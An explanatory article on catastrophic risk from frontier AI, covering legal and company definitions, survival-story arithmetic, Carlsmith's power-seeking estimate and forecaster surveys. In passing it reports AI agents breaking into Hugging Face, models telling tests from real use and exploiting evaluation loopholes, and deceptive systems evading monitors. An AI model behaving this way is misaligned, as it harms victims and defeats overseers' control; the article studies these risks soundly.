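# Catastrophic Risk from AI Without Structured Safety Measures: The Argument, the Guardrails and the Evidence

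## What the claim says and what counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that an advanced AI system causes, or helps people cause, harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic damage. Many researchers, several governments and the heads of leading AI companies consider this risk serious unless developers work under structured safety measures. These are procedures that set in advance how developers test a system, what limits they keep to and who checks their work. The claim chiefly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies that build them include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

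A general-purpose model can write text, answer questions, produce computer code and do many other tasks. It learns these abilities by training on very large amounts of data, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to improve its outputs. Engineers do not program these abilities individually, and they discover many of them only by testing. New abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which experts from many countries wrote for governments.

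An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, to finish a task. A chatbot's bad advice does no harm unless somebody follows it, but an agent can do damage before anybody steps in. The underlying models have also become far more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI firms. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them. The model needed suitable tools and access for this, but no step-by-step human direction.

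Such systems can cause harm through misuse or misalignment. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. At its worst, misalignment could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

### Where the line for catastrophe lies

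An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing its ability to shape its future. It is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk. Outcomes vary enormously in severity between one very bad incident and extinction, and people use quite different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe.

The most exact definition is a legal one, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting with no meaningful human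 oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes two kinds of harm, however large: harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from information that anyone could get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. The second exclusion roughly limits the law to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. An AI-run fraud that took $2,000 from each of a million people would exceed the monetary threshold in total, but a court might have to decide whether it was one incident or a million.

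SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Computing power is only a stand-in for ability, and the California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too.

The number 50 is arbitrary. In an earlier draft of the bill, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, the threshold was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. Legislators halved that number and kept the billion-dollar threshold.

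The companies have their own definitions, and OpenAI has two. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, closely follows the Californian numbers but mentions only deaths, while the statute also includes serious injuries. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's safety framework, the usual name for a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. It uses the term "severe harm" and sets a deliberately high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no number in its general definition. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls the plain meaning of the words, and Anthropic deals with the statutory thresholds in separate compliance documents.

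| Source | Harm to people | Economic harm | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | One incident, of a listed kind |
| OpenAI, legal framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion of property damage or loss | One incident |
| OpenAI, own framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | To be tracked most closely, a risk must be new, and its harm immediate or beyond remedy |
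| Anthropic, own framework | No number | No number | Existential threats, or fundamental destabilisation of global systems |

Anthropic gives a more concrete standard in one place, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. That pandemic killed millions of people, so even this standard is many thousands of times California's threshold.

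How plausible the claim is depends on which of these definitions is used. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks a hospital network and 60 patients die. That is a catastrophe under California's SB 53, but it falls far short of the threshold in OpenAI's framework and even further short of Anthropic's. To accept the claim under SB 53's definition, a person need only believe that an incident of roughly this size is a real possibility when safeguards are weak. Accepting it under an existential definition requires the much stronger belief that AI systems could become able to overpower or outlast every human attempt to stop them, and that some might do so.

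The evidence gets weaker in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media or weaknesses in cybersecurity. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Proof that criminals use AI in cyberattacks therefore supports the claim well at the lower threshold but rather weakly at the upper one.

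Much of the public disagreement seems to depend on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. The analysts interviewed for ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) split sharply over whether AI might escape human oversight and kill millions of people or everyone. Some thought this likely if the industry fails to impose adequate safeguards, while others called the scenario vague and far-fetched. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, considered the media attention to existential risk out of proportion to its likelihood. Yet all of them accepted that AI could do some kind of substantial harm. These views are consistent, because a person can accept the claim if a catastrophe means 50 deaths and reject it if it means extinction.

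### Guardrails, and what makes them structured

A guardrail is any technical, organisational or legal measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Examples include a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, a rule that two employees must approve access to a model's weights, and a statute. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Because a single guardrail can fail, developers use several together, a practice known as defence in depth.

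A structured safety approach is a set of guardrails tied together by a stated procedure for identifying risks, setting limits, testing the model, applying safeguards, deciding whether to go ahead, and letting others check. Such procedures often include a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says it will require stronger safeguards. They can also cover each stage of a model's development and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes confining models to sealed-off computer environments during research, testing their alignment and watching them closely once the company's own staff use them, and adding protections against misuse when the public gets access.

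The alternative is to fix problems ad hoc, after something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to handle most technology, because people who repair a fault after an accident know what the fault was and waste no money guarding against things that never happen. But it assumes that the first accident is survivable and that somebody can undo the damage. OpenAI points out that past experience gives little help with unprecedented risks, and that safeguards may have to come before any harm of the kind has occurred. Some releases are also irreversible, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them for anyone to download.

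In practice the two methods mix. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The rewrite looks partly like an ad hoc repair, because OpenAI had disclosed the month before that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. But Astra had also come near a cybersecurity threshold that OpenAI set in 2025, and a structured approach is supposed to have triggers of that sort. The new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. The two methods differ in whether anything besides harm can trigger a response. A developer with a structured approach can and should still learn from accidents.

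### A comparison of two risks

The claim is conditional. California's legislators wrote in their findings that advanced AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks "unless they are developed with careful diligence and reasonable precaution." This does not imply that a catastrophe is certain, or even likely.

It helps to write the claim out. Let C stand for a catastrophe before some given date, and S for structured safety measures at all the leading developers. The claim then has two parts:

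- P(C | no S), the probability of catastrophe without the measures, is high enough to matter.
- P(C | S), the probability with them, is substantially lower.

If, hypothetically, the probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent without the measures and 1 per cent with them, the measures remove four-fifths of the risk, although the odds were 19 to 1 against catastrophe even without them. If both probabilities are 5 per cent, the danger is real but the claim is false, because the measures do nothing. If the probability without the measures is one in a billion, they may remove all of the risk and still not be worth their cost. A critic can therefore dispute the first probability by doubting that AI is dangerous, or the second by doubting that anyone knows how to make it safe.

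"No S" means patchy, voluntary and mostly reactive safety measures rather than none at all, since companies already test their models and block some requests. The claim compares two versions of the same future, so a simple survey of developers would not reveal the difference between them. Developers with the most capable models are also likely to have the most elaborate safety frameworks, so a raw count might show frameworks and danger rising together even if every framework worked.

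In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for the conditional reading, in which the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The right choices, he says, can make it very small, though never zero. He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a throw of dice. Earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called the belief in inevitable doom both false and self-fulfilling. The conditional reading is convenient for someone who builds the technology, since it makes building it carefully acceptable. But it is also the reading that gives guardrails a point, because they would make no difference if catastrophe were certain or impossible.

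### How the claim arose

Fears about AI are older than the claim that it poses a catastrophic risk without structured safety measures. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans. Less than a decade later another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and people would be unable to stop them. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press article, cites both warnings and says of how reasonable such fears are in 2026, "No one knows."

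For decades this was a subject for specialists. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not propose how to do this. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

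Governments discussed the matter that November at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In their declaration, they agreed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and listed misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity among them. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first edition appeared in January 2025 and second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers have full discretion over the text and make no policy recommendations. The first edition also covered matters such as bias, privacy and copyright, but the second covers only risks that arise at the frontier. The report's standing comes partly from the range of views among its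 senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of such forecasts.

On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower AI development (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to meet even the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds, and expected the scale to grow if AI became more powerful "without the necessary guardrails". He proposed slowing gains in capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that development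 should be slower than it could be.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives push companies towards danger, but he opposed letting the industry police itself. A warning from someone with a stake in the industry may still be right, and it has to be judged on evidence that outsiders can examine.

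### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

The 2026 report is itself an example. It drew on evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face, and by September it had placed Astra in the highest category of its cybersecurity scale. Neither event amounts to loss of control as the report defines it, and the conclusion may well have been correct at the time. But by autumn 2026, the companies had surpassed the models the report described.

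The dilemma is worst for existential risks, because the only conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. But acting early has its own risks, since a speculative danger can justify almost any measure if nobody may ask for proof, and a bad rule can be hard to remove. Many developers respond with "if-then" commitments, which postpone the most expensive safeguards until there is some evidence of danger, in the form of tests indicating that a model has crossed a capability threshold. This works only if the tests detect the danger in time, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

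## The argument step by step, and the probabilities people give it

The claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk without structured safety measures rests on four premises:

1. AI systems are able, or will become able, to cause a catastrophe or to give people decisive help in causing one.
2. At least one realistic route, through misuse or misalignment, leads from that ability to actual harm.
3. Ordinary commercial incentives and existing institutions, such as courts, insurers and police forces, do not reliably block the route.
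4. Structured safety measures would block it, or at least make the harm much less likely.

The premises about ability, routes and institutions support one half of the claim, that the risk without the measures is high enough to matter. The premise about the measures supports the other half, that they would lower the risk substantially. A person can accept one half without the other. For example, someone who thinks the danger is real and that nobody knows how to reduce it has little reason to want safety frameworks, and may have good reason to want a ban.

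The premise about ability is the most empirical, since engineers can test what a model does, although those tests can't settle forecasts about later models. Whether ability will turn into mass harm is also a factual question, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so people have to extrapolate from smaller incidents and laboratory studies. The premise about institutions is based on the record of other industries, and people must judge how closely AI resembles them. Whether the measures work is an empirical question in principle, but nobody can observe the same decade both with and without them. How much risk is "enough to matter", and how much delay or expense is worth accepting to reduce it, are value judgements.

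The word "catastrophe" also has to keep the same meaning throughout the argument. If the evidence for the premises only concerns harm at California's threshold, it doesn't establish a conclusion about extinction.

### Four ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, examine a shorter argument about the extreme end of the scale. It has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The philosophers then ask how humanity might come through. They describe four "survival stories", each of which makes one of the premises false:

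- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals.

The paper defines destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes cases in which AI systems hold political power but people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. It also considers the next few thousand years, which matters a great deal because a technical plateau lasting until 2050 is fairly plausible, but one lasting until the year 5000 is much less so.

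Each story has its own difficulty. Cappelen and colleagues doubt the technical plateau story because AI systems may speed up AI progress, and because millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and of weapons might be a threat even if none were cleverer than a person. They concede that training data may run short and that larger language models may never learn to plan well, but think these obstacles matter more for the coming decades than for the coming millennia. A ban would require the whole world to agree, even though each country and company would gain by continuing to develop AI. Alignment is difficult because humans and AI systems may compete for the same scarce resources, and because humans plan to control the systems, which puts their goals in conflict. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, but there are limits to how reliable people can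 make it.

Cappelen and colleagues say their approach moves the burden of proof to optimists. They argue that stories of survival are speculative, as stories of destruction are, and that an optimist should be able to say which survival story to believe. This demand is fair, but it weakens the optimist's case less than it seems to, because an optimist can spread some confidence over all four stories and over others that nobody has thought of. The philosophers allow for "other survival stories" and leave the reader to add them to the calculation.

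Humanity is destroyed only if every story fails, so the calculation multiplies four conditional probabilities: that the technical plateau fails, that the ban fails given that the plateau has failed, that alignment fails given both of those failures, and that oversight fails given all three. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25 per cent. The paper also calculates the result for people with other attitudes. In the table, each story's figure is its chance of success once the earlier ones have failed.

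| Attitude | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

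These products are correct. Two other figures in the paper are wrong, though neither error damages the argument. For somebody who gives each story a chance of between 5 and 25 per cent, the philosophers put the probability of destruction between roughly 24 and 81 per cent. The lower figure should be 32 per cent, which is 0.75 to the fourth power; 24 per cent would be correct for five layers. They also write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their probabilities of destruction. Their probabilities of survival are 99.99 and 34.39 per cent, which differ by a factor of about three.

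Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent. Suppose an optimist gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, the optimist must also believe that alignment or oversight has more than a 75 per cent chance of succeeding if neither plateau happens, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The philosophers consider such attitudes quite strong, but 75 per cent is not extreme confidence, and some engineers would be as confident about most problems they expect to solve. Multiplying the probabilities can't settle whether the optimist's estimates are right, since it only shows what follows from them.

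People often call the result P(doom), the probability that AI will destroy humanity. It is a different quantity from either of the two probabilities in the claim about structured measures. A ban, alignment research and monitoring are all guardrails in a broad sense, so anyone who estimates P(doom) has already guessed how many of them humanity will adopt and how well they will work. With C for a catastrophe and S for the structured measures, as before,

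P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(no S) × P(C | no S).

Suppose the risk is 1 per cent with the measures and 5 per cent without them, and there is an even chance that developers adopt them. P(C) is then 3 per cent. A forecaster who thinks guardrails make no difference could also report 3 per cent, so readers cannot tell from P(C) alone how much a forecaster thinks guardrails matter.

### When safeguards fail together

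In a simpler version of the arithmetic, four independent safeguards each fail half the time, so all four fail together 6.25 per cent of the time. Cappelen and colleagues make each probability conditional on the earlier failures, so they do not assume independence. But conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, and a person who forgets to consider what the earlier failures would imply about the world will assume independence by accident.

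The mistake can be large. Somebody who thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist in the table are equally likely to be right would give each safeguard a 50 per cent chance of failing, as the moderate optimist does. But the probability that all four fail would be 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.6561, or about 33 per cent, more than five times the moderate optimist's figure. It is higher because each failure is evidence that the pessimist is right. Once the first safeguard has failed, the chance that the second fails rises from 50 to 82 per cent, and once three have failed, the chance that the last one fails is about 90 per cent. If the four safeguards always failed together, the probability that all four fail would be 50 per cent.

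It is easy to find single causes that would weaken more than one safeguard. A race between countries that makes a ban impossible also leaves less time for alignment research. An AI system that is good at deception could pass an alignment test and then evade the monitors.

The failure of one safeguard can also make another more likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city, so nobody bans further development. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the technology had failed in 2030, a ban might have succeeded. The researchers recommend preparing to use accidents and near accidents as occasions for tighter rules. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing one usually saves lives and may hardly change the chance of a ban. Shared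 causes of failure still seem the more important kind of dependence, since a race or a deceptive system could disable several safeguards at once.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a well-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report first circulated in 2021. It covers misalignment but not misuse. Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power. To estimate how likely such systems are to disempower humanity by 2070, he gave each step towards that outcome a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

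| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
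| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised the total from about 5 per cent to more than 10. Small changes in the steps are enough to produce a rise of that size. If the first five probabilities rise from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40 per cent to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46, the total is 10.4 per cent, though no single step has moved by more than 12 points. Nobody can estimate how hard alignment will be to within 12 points, so the difference between 5 and 10 per cent means rather little.

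Breaking an argument into many steps can also lower the final probability for no good reason. Suppose a person gives each of six steps a probability of 80 per cent, which multiplies out to about 26 per cent. Somebody then splits every step in two. If the person's beliefs have not changed, each half should get about 89 per cent, and the total stays at 26. But people are reluctant to write down numbers close to 100 per cent, and if this person writes 80 again for all twelve, the total drops to 7 per cent. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A related mistake is to judge each step on its own, forgetting that it may be more likely once the earlier steps have happened.

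Splitting an estimate into parts can also raise it. Somebody who lists five separate routes to catastrophe and gives each an independent 5 per cent chance gets a total of 23 per cent, and can raise it further by adding routes. A chain like Carlsmith's misses the other routes, while people who list routes may count nearly the same disaster twice. The individual steps are therefore the most useful part of such an estimate, because people can dispute them one at a time. Carlsmith's step about incentives, for example, is the one a government can most directly change.

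### Who has to prove what

If nobody can estimate the probability well, the burden of proof matters, and Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* places it on those who see no danger. Companies are racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human experts at basically any cognitive task, and nobody knows how to make such a system reliably behave as its developers intend. Some possible outcomes, such as extinction, are so bad that even a small probability deserves attention. Anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should therefore have very strong evidence, and Bengio finds that the usual arguments fall far short of that.

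Bengio answers the objection that AI systems merely predict the next word by arguing that the danger depends on what a system can do, however it works. He says that nobody knows whether human-level AI is decades away, as some people expect, and that laws and treaties can themselves take years or decades to put in place. He also argues that AI could become dangerous without matching every human ability. Matching the best researchers at AI research would be enough, because a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of one trained model and greatly multiply its research staff.

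The argument about stakes can be tested with some arithmetic. Let L be the loss in a catastrophe and K the cost of the safety measures. The measures are worth having if

[P(C | no S) − P(C | S)] × L > K.

Suppose L is 8 billion lives, and the measures delay new medicines, causing 100,000 deaths. The measures are then worth having if they lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 80,000. Bengio is right that the stakes matter, because they make precautions worthwhile at probabilities that people would ignore in ordinary life.

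However, the term in brackets is a difference. High stakes do not make a catastrophe more likely or show that a particular measure would prevent one. If a strict national law drove development to a country with laxer rules, and this raised the risk, the difference would be negative and the same enormous L would count against the law. People who propose a measure therefore bear part of the burden of proof, and need some reason to think it lowers the risk.

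Bengio bases his case for precaution on a long trend of rising capability and the lack of any proven method of control, as well as on the stakes, and he accepts that people must weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers. That is a reasonable answer to the familiar objection that anyone can invent a story in which a new technology kills everybody, and that society cannot demand proof of safety in every case. But the lack of a proven method shows only that developers cannot promise safety, not that their systems would turn against people. His argument justifies asking developers for evidence before they build more powerful systems, though on its own it does not support any particular estimate of the risk.

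Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, start from the opposite presumption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. A new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change their habits, rules and equipment to use it. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

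Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. Capability is what a system can do in a test, while power is the ability to change the world, and an AI system has only as much power as people give it or fail to deny it. A bank, for example, does not give a program control of its accounts just because the program passed an exam. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept much of the premise about AI's abilities but dispute the step from ability to harm. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and they would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than restrict a technology on the basis of probability estimates. Kapoor and colleagues returned to this argument in November 2026.

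Their distinction identifies a gap in the argument for catastrophe, since a high score on a mathematics test gives a system no control over power stations. But the view of AI as a normal technology offers more reassurance about a gradual handover of the economy than about a cyberattack, because the victim of an attack does not need to have adopted AI. Hugging Face had not given OpenAI's agents any authority when they broke in. Slow adoption on average also gives little protection against the fastest adopters. These include the AI companies, whose models already write most of their software.

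### What the forecasters say

In the best-known survey of these estimates, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had presented or published work at leading AI venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how newspapers reduced the result to a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts had asked the question in four ways. The median answer was 5 per cent or more, and between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to DailyAI.

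Katja Grace, who led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. But some weaknesses are hard to remove. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, and knowing how to train a neural network does not make someone a good judge of wars or epidemics.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, tried to get better estimates by having 169 people argue with each other in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

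That gap may partly reflect who took part. About 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had been to meetings of effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about AI. The wording of a question can matter even more. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5 per cent with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

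For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute also gathered 22 people who already disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. That is more than 160 times the 0.12 per cent given by the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters. The estimates are so far apart that their average would not represent either group's view.

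The Forecasting Research Institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same kinds of people every few months. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The largest group of experts was research staff at policy think tanks, and the others included computer scientists, economists and people from industry. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophe, and its results are in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's population dies within five years. They gave estimates for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and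 physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts without assuming either scenario.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts' estimate is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A low estimate from those forecasters partly reflects their expectation that people will adopt guardrails, so it isn't proof that guardrails are unnecessary.

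The same experts think a much smaller disaster is far more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. The public's estimate was 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters have generally been the group least worried about extinction, so their 70 per cent is good evidence that the claim is plausible at something like the Californian threshold.

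*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a large study, comes close to comparing a world with guardrails to one without. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated those within their own expertise under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

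Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities in AI systems was 21.5 per cent, falling to 12 per cent with mitigations. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21 to 12 per cent, and the one for competition between developers fell from about 17 to 7 per cent. So the experts expected even modest efforts to remove about half of these risks. We would expect this result if the claim about structured measures were true, but it is evidence of what experts believe, since nobody has observed the mitigations working. The mitigations were also described so briefly that different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

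The estimated probabilities are harder to believe than the estimated reductions in them. The LEAP forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the first event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage would come by 2031, if one happens at all. Yet Saeri and colleagues' experts gave nearly as high a chance, for one kind of risk alone, to a disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. Some of the difference may come from the intangible harms, which have no clear threshold, and some from the use of averages, which a few very high answers can pull upwards. Adding up the probabilities of the 24 risks would also be wrong, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated.

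AI models now make such forecasts too. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute combined the answers of four leading models, whose median was 0.47 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030 and 6 per cent by 2050. For 2050 the individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. The best models had recently matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, which is some reason to take their forecasts seriously. But the models were trained on what people have written about AI risk, so their forecasts are hardly independent evidence.

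The most alarming numbers come from inside the industry. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that a leading researcher at Anthropic gave that estimate after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Such people may know about models that outsiders have never seen, but they are a few individuals who chose to speak, and a number given in an interview often lacks a date or a definition. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute attributes to Amodei an estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction within a few decades, but he told the news outlet Axios in 2025 that things might go "really, really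 badly", which could include many outcomes other than extinction.

However, concern extends beyond a few insiders. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. For the reason Bengio gives, a person can hold this view about policy while thinking catastrophe unlikely.

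### What a poor record on capability implies

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, included his own mistakes. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

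Forecasts were furthest off on unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that in LEAP's first year, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

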